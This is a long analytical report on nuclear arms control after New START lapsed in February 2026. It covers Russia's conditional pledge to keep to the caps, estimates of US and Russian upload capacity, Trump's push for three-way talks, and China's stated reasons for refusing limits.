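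Putin announced in late February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications that day. Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine before Russia would return, and wanted future talks to cover British and French weapons. The treaty allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice, but Washington held that the suspension had no legal force and that Russia was still bound. The United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia refused. The United States then withheld its own data update and, from June, most of its notifications.

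Russia said throughout that it would respect the caps. The State Department told Congress in January 2025 that it had high confidence Russia had taken no large-scale action to exceed them in 2024. The department could not certify Russia's compliance with the treaty, but judged that the violations did not threaten American security.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's caps for a year after it expired if the United States did the same and took no steps that would upset the balance of deterrence. He offered no inspections or data. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) records that in January he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." By 4 February 2026 Moscow had still received no formal answer. Accepting the offer probably would not have required a Senate vote,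 since it called only for a political commitment.

The treaty expired on 5 February. Trump posted that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one, and Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then issued a statement rejecting Putin's offer and calling New START a "bad deal". Washington had not answered the offer before the treaty expired, which may be why some accounts say that Trump ignored it and others say that he turned it down.

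### The talks in Abu Dhabi

On the day the treaty expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that Russian officials had negotiated with Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner in Abu Dhabi, on the margins of talks about Ukraine. One source said both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they discussed a replacement. A US official said nobody would formalize this in law. Another source confirmed the negotiations but not an agreement, so the headline was stronger than the reporting supported.

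Peskov confirmed the next day that the subject had come up in Abu Dhabi and that both sides saw the need to start talks soon. But he said any extension could only be formal and called an informal one "hard to imagine", according to Fortune (2026). When asked about a gentlemen's agreement on 16 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement," but added that the matter was still in the president's hands, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

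The talks took place, but two officials who would have had reason to know of a deal, one from each side, declined to confirm one. The negotiators did make progress on another subject. The US military's European Command announced that the two countries would resume high-level military contacts, The Financial Express (2026) reported.

Russia's position since then does not depend on any deal. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia's assurance would hold "only as long as the United States does not exceed" the caps, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

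### Losses in 2023 and losses in 2026

Inspections under New START, which let each government check the other's warheads in person, had stopped almost six years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Regular data exchanges and most notifications had also stopped by the middle of 2023.

The legal obligation ended with the treaty. Before expiry, a Russian force of 1,700 deployed warheads, by the treaty's count, would have been a breach. Now it would break only a conditional promise, which Russia can quickly withdraw. The United States has not made that promise. The expiry also ended Article X, which prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification, for example by jamming them, and from concealing its weapons in ways that would defeat them. This clause mattered more in the treaty's last three years than during the years of inspections,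 because Russia and the United States had come to depend entirely on those means.

Until the treaty expired, Russia could have resumed inspections by letting American inspectors back in, under rules both sides already knew. Now the two countries would have to negotiate new rules. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative has pointed out, the expiry also ended the State Department's annual reports to Congress on Russian compliance, which were a regular source of information on Russia's forces.

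### How many warheads each side could add

With no cap, the number of warheads each country can add depends on how many it has in storage, how many places are free on its missiles, and how fast crews can load them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* gives estimates for each part of the US and Russian forces. The table combines these with the loading times that Kristensen and colleagues give for Russia.

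| Force | United States could add | Russia could add | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | about 400 | about 400 | up to several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 (800–900 if full) | 200–300 | months |
| Bombers | about 500 from central depots | hundreds | hours to weeks for weapons already at the bases |

The American figure for land-based missiles comes from the roughly 200 Minuteman missiles that could carry three warheads instead of one. For submarines, the lower range is more realistic, because planners couldn't fire a small number of warheads from a submarine whose missiles were all full, and each boat would have to return to port in turn for loading. The figure for bombers is the up to 800 weapons the United States has for them, minus the about 300 at bomber bases that are already in the deployed total.

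The United States now deploys an estimated 1,770 warheads. Adding 400, 450 and 500 would bring the total to 3,120, an increase of about three-quarters. If submarine missiles were fully loaded, they would add 850 warheads instead of 450, and the total would be 3,520. That is about double the current number and almost the whole American stockpile of 3,700.

For Russia, the number of warheads in storage is the tighter limit. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 810 strategic warheads in reserve. Adding all of them to the 1,796 deployed gives 2,606, an increase of 45 percent. They also cite their 2023 estimate of up to 60 percent. The percentages may differ partly because of the starting point, since 2,606 is 68 percent more than the 1,549 warheads in Russia's last treaty declaration. Knox (2026) warns in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that deployed forces could double within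 a few years. The arithmetic supports this for the United States, but to double its deployed force, Russia would have to build new warheads, bring back retired ones or draw on those meant for shorter-range weapons.

All of this would take time. Knox's other estimate, hundreds more weapons within weeks, is plausible mainly because loading bombers would be the fastest step. It would also be the most visible step, and it would expose live weapons to accidents and theft. The Federation of American Scientists considers a maximum upload by either country highly unlikely. It expects that some systems might get extra warheads early and that others would follow gradually over several years.

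### Conduct since February

Neither country is publicly known to have gone above the old caps. Russia has kept modernizing, which New START allowed. On 12 May it announced a successful test of the Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile that is years behind schedule. This was the missile's first known successful flight since April 2022. Kristensen and colleagues found that upgrades to missiles and bombers were well behind plan. These delays make a rapid Russian build-up less likely in the near term, but Russia could still load more warheads on missiles it already has.

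The evidence on the American side is thinner. Congress has paid for reopening the submarine tubes, but that work faces strong internal opposition and could take months or years. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told RIA Novosti that Washington was not yet speaking of a direct increase in warheads, but had confirmed it was ready to use its upload capacity and to re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons. Gatilov was blaming the United States for the end of the treaty, so he would have had good reason to mention a breach of the old caps if Moscow had seen one.

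Talks on a replacement have not begun. On 5 August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue between the two countries and that Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals. The Kremlin sounded more eager by late September. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports Peskov saying that talks should have started "yesterday" because the subject would need long and meticulous work by experts. After Shenzhen, Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format. He wants the five recognized nuclear powers to freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers.

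### The argument over the lapse

Those who think the lapse is dangerous worry mainly about how each side's planners will respond if the other adds warheads. Russia and the United States both designed their modernization programmes assuming that the other would stay within New START's limits. Without caps or data, the Federation of American Scientists argues, planners on each side will assume the worst and build accordingly, and each country will end up with hundreds more warheads aimed at it. China would then have even less reason to accept limits. Knox adds that the two countries' deployed strategic weapons had been under limits since 1972.

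Many American critics of the treaty object first to Russia's behaviour. In a passage quoted by Schneider (2026) in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Rubio argued that a treaty needs at least two parties and that after 2023 the United States would have been binding only itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) wrote to Rubio in January that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly" violated the treaty. Critics also point to what the caps left out, above all Russia's shorter-range weapons and some new types such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

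The charge that the United States was binding only itself under New START is overstated. Russia committed a serious breach by destroying the verification system, but the State Department found no large-scale violation of the caps, so as far as anyone could tell they still restrained both countries. The treaty did leave out some weapons, but letting the caps expire did nothing to bring those weapons under control.

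China gives the critics a better argument. Negotiators set the limit of 1,550 warheads when the United States had one large nuclear rival to deter. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission warned that there would soon be two, and it recommended preparing to put more warheads on existing missiles. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that the limits were "no longer relevant in 2026" for this reason. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that the treaty came from "a bygone era", according to Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026). On this view even one year of restraint was harmful, because adding warheads takes several years and one renewal tends to lead to another.

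Supporters of Putin's offer replied that another year under the caps would not have stopped the United States from planning and preparing to upload, and would have given Washington time to decide what to do about China without also worrying about new Russian deployments. Some added that Russia could build up faster than the United States. They seem to have been right about the one extra year. China had 34 deployed warheads in January 2026 by SIPRI's estimate, the commission was writing about 2027 to 2035, and the United States has apparently stayed under the caps anyway. The critics have a stronger case against keeping the 1,550-warhead limit into the 2030s, when China may have well over 1,000 warheads, but nobody had proposed that.

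Washington's refusal left it free to add warheads without breaking a promise. The United States has also benefited from Russian restraint so far, although Moscow can end that at any time. The year Putin originally offered ends on 5 February 2027, and he has said Russia will then consider whether to keep observing the limits.

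## Trump's calls for three-way arms control since his first term

Trump's officials rejected Putin's one-year offer because they wanted a treaty that would also limit China. Trump has been asking for such a treaty since 2019, but no American official is known to have told Moscow or Beijing how many warheads each of the three countries should be allowed to keep.

### The first attempt, 2019 and 2020

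When Trump first called for a three-way deal, New START was due to expire in February 2021. China's stockpile was still small. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the text of a speech in Geneva, DiNanno (2026) recalled concerns in the first Trump administration that China might double its stockpile. The stockpile has since roughly tripled.

Trump wanted China to join arms control negotiations that had always been between Washington and Moscow. In 2020 his officials tried to persuade China to attend a three-way summit with Russia, or at least to commit to negotiations. China agreed to neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Is Open to Nuclear Talks*, and the US officials held talks with the Russians alone. Moscow did not refuse wider negotiations outright, but said that if China had to take part, Britain and France should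 too.

The Arms Control Association's *The Deal That Trump Can Secure With Russia* (2025) blames the failure partly on Trump's national security team, which had convinced him to try to include China. Nobody can know whether Russia would have signed a two-way agreement that year. But the demand for a third participant led to demands for a fourth and a fifth, and the effort came near the end of a presidential term. Rubio later pointed out that past agreements took years to negotiate even with two parties. Trump left office in January 2021 with no new agreement, and within weeks the American and Russian governments extended the existing one.

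At Davos in January 2025, Trump said that he and Putin had discussed "denuclearization of our two countries, and China would have come along". China's conduct in 2020 does not support his claim that it would have joined.

### "Denuclearization" in 2025

Trump's second attempt began with his Davos remark. Peskov answered on 24 January that there was something to talk about and that the two sides had lost time. In February Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that he wanted to restart arms control talks with Russia and China, and hoped all three countries would eventually halve their defence budgets. "There's no reason for us to be building brand new nuclear weapons," he said, according to Ukrinform's *Trump wants denuclearization talks with Russia and China*, which relays an Associated Press report.

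This was the closest Trump came to offering something in return, since the United States could have slowed or trimmed its very expensive modernization programme. He did not turn the remark into a proposal, and the programme continued.

For the rest of the year Trump dealt mostly with Russia. In July he told a Russian news agency that New START was "not an agreement you want expiring" (Liang, 2025, *Trump, Putin Signal Arms Control Interest*). After meeting Putin in Alaska in August, he said that arms control had come up, but Arms Control Today later wrote that the meeting had ended before the two men got to the subject. Both accounts could be true if someone mentioned it in passing, but neither describes a negotiation. In September Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump praised the offer, but his government did not reply.

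The Arms Control Association's *On Nuclear Disarmament* reported in October 2025, almost nine months after Trump returned to office, that there was no indication that he or his team had proposed arms control or risk-reduction talks to China. If that is right, China had no American proposal to accept or refuse in 2025, only Trump's remarks to audiences and reporters.

### Rubio's "new era"

At the start of 2026 it was still unclear whether Trump regarded China's participation as a condition or a preference. On 7 January he told the *New York Times* that including the Chinese would be appropriate, "but I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". Four weeks later Rubio described the president's position differently, telling reporters that it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (quoted in Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

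The US position was no clearer on New START's last day. According to Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, the day began with a news report of a six-month understanding with Russia, but Trump then announced that he wanted a new and modernized treaty instead. From then on, his officials followed Rubio's position.

In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, an essay dated the day after the expiry, Rubio set out three principles. Arms control could no longer involve only the United States and Russia. Washington would not accept terms that harmed it or overlook violations for the sake of an agreement. It would also negotiate from a position of strength, so Russia and China should not expect it to stand still while they expanded their forces. Rubio conceded that the process would take time.

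DiNanno gave more detail the same day in Geneva, at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum where governments negotiate on weapons. He said a new agreement should take account of all Russian nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones and new types such as the nuclear-powered Skyfall cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, and should address the growth of China's stockpile. He wanted the agreement to be verifiable and enforceable, but did not propose a ceiling for any country.

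Much of the speech argued that earlier bargains had been unfair. DiNanno's main example was a set of parallel pledges from 1991 and 1992, when George H. W. Bush, Gorbachev and then Boris Yeltsin each promised to withdraw or destroy shorter-range weapons. These were political commitments without legal force. DiNanno said that the United States kept its side while Russia modernized and expanded the weapons it had promised to give up. The same objection applies equally to Putin's offer, which was also a political commitment without inspections, and to any quick three-way deal, because any deal Trump could conclude at a summit would almost certainly take the same form.

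DiNanno also said that New START had covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. That comparison is misleading because it measures deployed American weapons against Russia's entire stockpile. The warheads counted under the treaty in the last declarations, from 2022, equal about 38 percent of SIPRI's 2026 estimate of the American stockpile (1,420 of 3,700) and 35 percent of its estimate of the Russian one (1,549 of 4,400). DiNanno has a better case on shorter-range weapons alone, of which Russia has about nine times as many as the United States.

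Neither man offered Moscow or Beijing anything in exchange. DiNanno said that the United States, no longer restrained by the treaty, could expand and diversify its current forces and build new shorter-range nuclear weapons. A year earlier Trump had seen no reason to build new nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible if the weapons are meant as bargaining chips, to be traded later for Russian and Chinese concessions. The phrase "position of strength" suggests something like that, but DiNanno presented the new weapons as a way to strengthen deterrence and did not say that any were meant to be traded.

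The replies came within days and closely resembled those of 2020. Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026) reports that Gatilov told the conference Russia would take part if Britain and France did. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once ran the Russian defence ministry's treaty directorate, later explained the objection more bluntly to Averre (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*. He said that arms control should be between equals, and that each country has its own list of states to deter. Russia's list, he said, includes the United States, Britain and France, but not China. If China joined, he argued, India and Pakistan would also have to. He also asked whether Russia would have to open its whole arsenal to the British in return for a look at their "three-and-a-half nuclear submarines".

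Russia's condition therefore partly reflects a real concern, but it is also convenient because it lets Moscow favour talks in principle while asking for participants whom Washington cannot order to attend.

Beijing said it would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Later in the month its ambassador, Shen Jian, said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks, according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. He also urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer, which would have required nothing of China.

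### Talks between officials

China and Russia both refused a three-way negotiation but still met the Americans. On 23 February a US delegation met Russian officials in Geneva, and it was due to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). TRT World reported that an American official called these talks "a little bit more substantive" and said Washington had also spoken to Britain and France several times in recent weeks. The United States was therefore already holding separate consultations with all the countries that Russia wanted in the negotiations.

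On 29 April, at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York, Yeaw said the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" and had also presented proposals among the five recognized nuclear powers (*Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The proposals covered "possible initial steps" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. He said he was encouraged that Russia and China had shown some willingness to engage on these subjects. Two days later he called the proposals "concrete" and said they would provide a basis for further arms control if the others agreed to them.

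By Yeaw's own description, these were preliminaries. A government can exchange information about its forces, or promise notice of a test, while continuing to enlarge its arsenal. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that diplomatic sources could not confirm that Washington had delivered a written proposal. The sources may not have seen it, or the Americans may have presented their ideas orally.

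Flying home from a state visit to Beijing on 15 May, Trump told reporters that he had raised denuclearization with Xi. "I got a very positive response," he said, but he did not want to say anybody had committed. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reported that he wanted a pact capping the number of warheads each country holds. Trump rejected a reporter's suggestion that this meant extending New START and adding China.

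The Chinese account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House repeated the phrase two days later. American officials normally use "strategic stability" to mean the nuclear balance. Davenport notes that the Chinese phrase covers politics and economics as much as military power, so the two governments could adopt the same words without agreeing to discuss nuclear weapons.

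Trump also gave Beijing a reason to link nuclear arms control to Taiwan. He said he had discussed American arms sales to the island with Xi and was holding back a package worth $12–14 billion, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". China had already dropped its nuclear talks with the Biden administration over such sales. Trump did not say what he wanted in return, and there is no evidence that he offered to trade the package for nuclear limits.

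In June Trump again called for an agreement with Russia and China. Charter 97's *Trump Proposed Concluding A Treaty With Russia And China* (2026) reports that he said the United States had the largest arsenal, Russia had the second largest, and China could match the United States in five years. SIPRI's figures put Russia first, and the Pentagon's forecast for China in 2030 might still be less than a third of the current American stockpile. Trump spoke of arsenals, though he may have meant launchers, and China already leads in launchers for intercontinental missiles.

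Trump pressed Xi for three-way negotiations again at their September summit, by the White House's account. Chinese officials did not mention it in theirs.

### The weeks around Shenzhen

By November Trump had been making the same request for months, yet *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) reported that his administration had surprised many observers by pushing for nuclear reductions at the summit. Perhaps the observers had stopped expecting his requests to lead anywhere.

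White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales told reporters on 13 November that Trump would discuss cutting the world's nuclear weapons and that he considered their "proliferation" very dangerous, according to Hunnicutt and Ward (2026), in *Trump to raise nuclear-arms cuts with Putin, Xi on Thursday*. Her answer treated disarmament and proliferation as one issue. On 16 November Trump went further and floated the idea of everyone getting rid of nuclear weapons. But his own officials did not expect the meeting to produce an agreement, according to *Trump plans nuclear talks with Xi and Putin* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

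Two days before the meeting, Peskov said that arms control urgently needed high-level discussion, but he did not suggest that this would begin in Shenzhen. China's announcement did not mention nuclear arms control.

At the table, Trump said that the three would be "exploring the potential for arms reduction in our own countries", and that this was very hard to do. "I love the concept of it," he told Reuters afterwards in a telephone call from his plane, but he said that negotiating it was very hard for him as president. The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin* (2026), which carried the interview, quotes his example that it is hard for somebody to say, "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half." He called the difficulty psychological. Trump said that Xi agreed with him on the concept, and that he himself would keep raising it.

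The figure of 4,000 is close to the American stockpile of 3,700, so Trump seems to have been describing his own reluctance at least as much as Putin's or Xi's. Half of that stockpile would be about 1,850 warheads, three times what China has. The remark is the most specific thing he is known to have said about the size of a cut, though it was not an offer. At a White House news conference the next day, he said he was not sure that denuclearization "can ever happen", according to Reuters' *Trump not sure if denuclearisation 'can ever happen'* (2026). He had suggested four days earlier that everyone abolish their weapons.

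### The missing numbers and the missing negotiator

A proposal for three-way limits would need at least a list of the weapons it covers, a number for each country and a way to verify compliance. DiNanno supplied most of a list for Russia but said less about Chinese or American forces. Yeaw's proposals may contain ideas on transparency that could develop into verification. No public statement gives the numbers, and Trump used "half" to explain why a cut would be hard. American officials may have mentioned figures in private, but it would then be odd that Chinese and Russian officials, who have criticized so much else in American policy, never complained about them.

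It is also unclear who would negotiate for the United States. Averre calls DiNanno the administration's top arms control official, and DiNanno set out the policy in February. Yeaw has spoken for it at later conferences. But Witkoff and Kushner discussed New START's limits with the Russians in Abu Dhabi, and Trump has approached Xi and Putin himself. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator for New START and led months of talks with Russia alone, but nobody is publicly known to have that job for talks with both Russia and China.

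At the end of May the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a workshop on three-way nuclear diplomacy. Its reading list, *Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), opens with questions for the participants, including what the three governments would want to discuss if they agreed to talk. A research workshop does not make policy, but specialists would have had little need to ask this if the administration had already circulated a draft treaty.

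### Is the push serious?

Kimball thinks Trump does not understand how disarmament happens. After the 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen, Kimball wrote for his organization, the Arms Control Association, that disarmament "requires more than diplomatic theater and photo opportunities" and that all three leaders need to have senior diplomats and experts work on balanced proposals. The association had complained in February, in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), that Trump had talked about denuclearization since 2019 without advancing a coherent plan.

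This criticism seems fair for 2025 but needs qualifying for 2026, when US officials met the Russians and the Chinese and drew up ideas on transparency and testing. They also held what the State Department described as mid-level talks on China's force levels, alongside meetings of the five nuclear powers. But they were working on first steps, and did not visibly prepare for the caps, cuts and occasionally abolition that Trump kept announcing. The sentence about dialogue in the Shenzhen declaration is much closer to their work than to his speeches.

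Despite the charge of display, the evidence suggests that Trump means what he says about nuclear weapons, though he may be badly prepared to negotiate. Gottemoeller, who has no political reason to flatter him, told Averre that Trump "really hates nuclear weapons" and has made that clear since the 1980s, when he was a property developer who wanted to be an arms control negotiator. *Trump puts nuclear weapons on the agenda*, from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, calls his first-term record with Russia, North Korea and Iran a failure but stresses that he took a personal interest in each.

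His defenders have a more substantial argument about China. Rubio and DiNanno argue that the two-rival objection to New START applies to any treaty with Russia alone. According to Peczeli and colleagues, Rubio believes serious arms control is possible only after the United States ends its restraint, but he does not reject arms control itself. Yeaw adds that without insight into China's plans, American planners have to prepare for the worst. Some specialists outside the government accept the aims. CISAC's *What comes after New START?*, a commentary from a Stanford University security research centre, says that bringing in China and limiting all Russian warheads "make good sense" as goals.

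These goals make sense, but making them conditions for doing anything with Russia is a problem, because China had refused in 2020 and refused again within days of Rubio's essay. While the United States waits for China, Russia's forces, which are far larger than China's, remain without agreed limits. Trump did not hold consistently to the argument either, having said in January that he would deal with Russia alone. The defenders' case explains why the administration might dislike a long two-way treaty, but not why it had no three-way draft ready to replace one.

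The claim that only leaders can change China's position has some force, because Chinese officials are unlikely to reverse a public refusal without Xi's approval. Gottemoeller made a version of this argument before the summit, saying the Chinese had been so unwilling to discuss nuclear controls that a commitment from Xi to work with the other two leaders on nuclear stability would be "a very positive step". She suggested a broad framework, with no ceilings or timetable, in which the three leaders would commit to pursuing disarmament talks and technical work could then begin.

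Trump got less than that, since the declaration promises talks on risks and proliferation, not disarmament. Still, Xi endorsed a dialogue with both of the other countries, which Chinese diplomats had not offered in February. It is uncertain how much of this Trump's personal approach achieved. In April, before the Beijing visit, Yeaw had reported that China was willing to engage on initial steps, and China has been part of a formal dialogue on nuclear matters among the five nuclear powers since 2010. Trump met Xi three times between May and November and raised the subject each time. The only evidence that Xi changed his position on limits at all is Trump's statement that Xi agrees with the concept. The two may meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

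## Why China refuses three-way limits

China has published its reasons for refusing a three-way deal, though Trump has never published terms for one. The fullest account is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a white paper, or official policy statement, released on 27 November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes it as the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years. The white paper appeared ten weeks before New START expired, so it was not a reply to Rubio's call for a "new era" of arms control.

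### The case Beijing makes

In the white paper, the Chinese government argues that it keeps its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security" and has never joined an arms race. It says the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility for disarmament and should keep making "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It also says all the nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". By that reasoning, Trump is wrong to want China to accept restraints before the United States and Russia have cut further, and wrong to leave out Britain and France.

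China's refusal remained conditional in 2026, when officials said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". In October, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarized the official position that China's forces are nowhere near the scale of the American and Russian ones, that asking it to join three-way talks now is therefore unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible, and that the largest powers should first make deep cuts.

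Beijing does not say how deep the American and Russian cuts must be. The white paper gives no number or percentage, and the government's 2026 statements are no more specific, so nobody outside it can tell whether a cut of a quarter, a half or nine-tenths would make conditions "ripe". The two countries have reduced their arsenals before, as Beijing concedes when it asks them to "continue", but evidently not by enough. The Arms Control Association writes that Beijing has relied on this condition to avoid serious discussions, which is certainly easier to do when the condition has no number.

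China has made its own proposals, but they concern the use of nuclear weapons rather than how many each country has. It promises never to use them first "at any time and under any circumstances". In 1994 it sent the other four recognized nuclear powers a draft treaty under which all five would make each other the same promise. Russia and China exchanged that promise the same year. The United States and China agreed only to a joint declaration in 1998 that neither would target the other. China raised the idea of a five-way treaty or statement again in July 2024.

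China's government holds that each country should decide for itself what to disclose, in light of its own security, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. It cites its promise not to use nuclear weapons first as the best example of this openness. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that more detailed disclosure was never likely and not necessarily desirable.

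The Chinese government also complains at length about missile defence. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted such systems, and is now building Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space. China wants the United States to stop building it. The white paper does not explicitly make this a condition for talks on warheads, but a government that expects an enemy to shoot down some of its missiles has an obvious reason to want more of them.

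### How fast the arsenal is growing

Estimates of the growth differ because they start from different baselines. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and now puts it above 600, nearly three times as many. In *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, Zhang (2026) writes that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, to about 620. This suggests a 2019 stockpile not far below 310, well above the Pentagon's 2020 estimate. If the Pentagon's early figure was too low, part of the apparent tripling is a correction rather than new warheads. Both estimates still show that the arsenal has grown a great deal.

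The expansion became public in 2021. Satellite images clearly show the new silos but not their contents. US intelligence has concluded that China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to a January 2026 entry in the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. Outsiders cannot infer from that figure how many of the missiles have warheads on them.

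The Pentagon's projection of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 therefore depends on how quickly China fills the remaining silos and how many warheads it produces for them. US intelligence expects most of the 1,000 to be able to reach the United States. Some American officials go much further. Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament in February that China "may achieve parity within the next four or five years", Newsday reported. In May Senator Wicker called the build-up "a strategy designed to surpass the United States in the coming decade" (quoted in Dang, 2026, *US Senate warns of China's nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit*).

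For total stockpiles, Yeaw's forecast is very hard to believe. Even on the Pentagon's low baseline, China has added about 400 warheads in a little over five years, or 75 a year. To match the American stockpile of 3,700 within five years, it would have to add more than 600 a year. Overtaking the United States is more plausible if fewer kinds of warheads are counted. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, a Hudson Institute commentary, mentions estimates that China could pass the United States in the 2030s and links them to the large share of American warheads kept for bombers. These estimates seem to compare warheads on missiles, which would leave out much of the American arsenal.

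### What growth does to the argument

China's arsenal is still by far the smallest of the three. The United States has six warheads in its stockpile for every Chinese one. With today's American stockpile, that ratio would be about 17 to one using the Pentagon's 2020 estimate for China, and under four to one if China reaches 1,000 warheads. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, calls the Chinese stockpile nearly ten times smaller than the American and Russian ones, but the difference is only eight or nine times even with retired warheads included. China's argument from the size of its arsenal therefore still holds, but it weakens every year. The gap is a good reason to refuse an equal percentage cut but a poorer reason to refuse any ceiling, since a ceiling could be set well above China's current stockpile.

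China's claim to keep only a "minimum" force is harder to assess, because the government has not explained how it calculates the minimum. If 620 warheads are the minimum today, either a force half that size was inadequate or the requirement has risen. Better American missile defences could have raised it. But if the government can raise the minimum without explanation, other countries cannot tell from it where the growth will stop.

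China's argument that the largest nuclear powers should cut first still holds as its own arsenal grows, at least until the arsenals are comparable. The argument gained strength in 2026, when the treaty limiting American and Russian forces lapsed and Washington rejected Putin's offer to keep its caps for another year. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires China to pursue negotiations in good faith, which weakens its case. If Beijing's condition that the others cut first means something like parity, China's build-up is making that condition easier to meet. To come down to China's present level, the United States would have to give up 3,080 warheads and Russia 3,780. If China had 1,000 warheads, the cuts would be 2,700 and 3,400.

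A country can hold a no-first-use policy with an arsenal of any size. If it plans only to retaliate, it needs a force that can survive an attack, and how large that force must be depends on the attacker's weapons and defences. If China had 200 warheads, a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, and missile defences stopped half of the rest, ten would get through. If it had 600, 30 would get through. A Chinese planner who worries about American missiles and interceptors could therefore want to triple the force without intending to strike first.

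Nobody can verify the promise, and some of China's new capabilities would suit a different policy just as well. The government acknowledges that it is improving early warning and "rapid response". US intelligence believes that China is assembling what it needs for launch on warning, which means firing missiles from silos after sensors detect an attack but before it arrives. Launching on warning might still count as retaliation, but it fits badly with the white paper's phrase "striking only after being attacked" and would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

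China's argument against openness weakens most. Secrecy does protect a small force. If an attacker can destroy 95 percent of the missiles it locates, and it locates all 200 of a country's missiles, ten survive. If it locates only half, 105 survive. This gives China a serious reason to withhold a list of bases and mobile launchers like the one in the New START database, but little reason to withhold the total size of its arsenal. Britain and France, whose arsenals are between a third and a half the size of China's, have both declared the size of their stockpiles at some point. Satellites can also see silos, so China can hide only which of them are loaded. Secrecy also hurts China by giving American planners a reason to prepare for the worst.

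China's complaint about US missile defence has become stronger. In May 2025, China and Russia issued a joint statement calling Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, "deeply destabilizing". By that December, the Pentagon had awarded 18 contracts for prototype space-based interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association. American officials have not publicly offered to limit the system as part of a three-way deal.

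Some observers think the stated reasons do not explain China's refusal. "Beijing wants more nukes, not fewer," Sean King of the consultancy Park Strategies told Feng, who adds that Chinese leaders do not trust the United States and see its calls for arms control as an attempt to hold back their military. This may well be right, but the official case could still be sincere, since a government can believe that the larger powers should go first and also want more weapons in the meantime. One way to find out would be to press China on how large the American and Russian cuts should be, since a government that only wanted time to build would have good reason to avoid answering.

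### Official contacts since 2023

China has talked to the United States about nuclear weapons on and off but has refused to negotiate limits on them. Faulkner's *US and China to hold long-awaited talks on nuclear arms control* reported that Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, were to lead the November 2023 meeting, the first such meeting since the Obama administration. There was no second round. In July 2024 China discontinued the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and a Chinese official said Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" they required.

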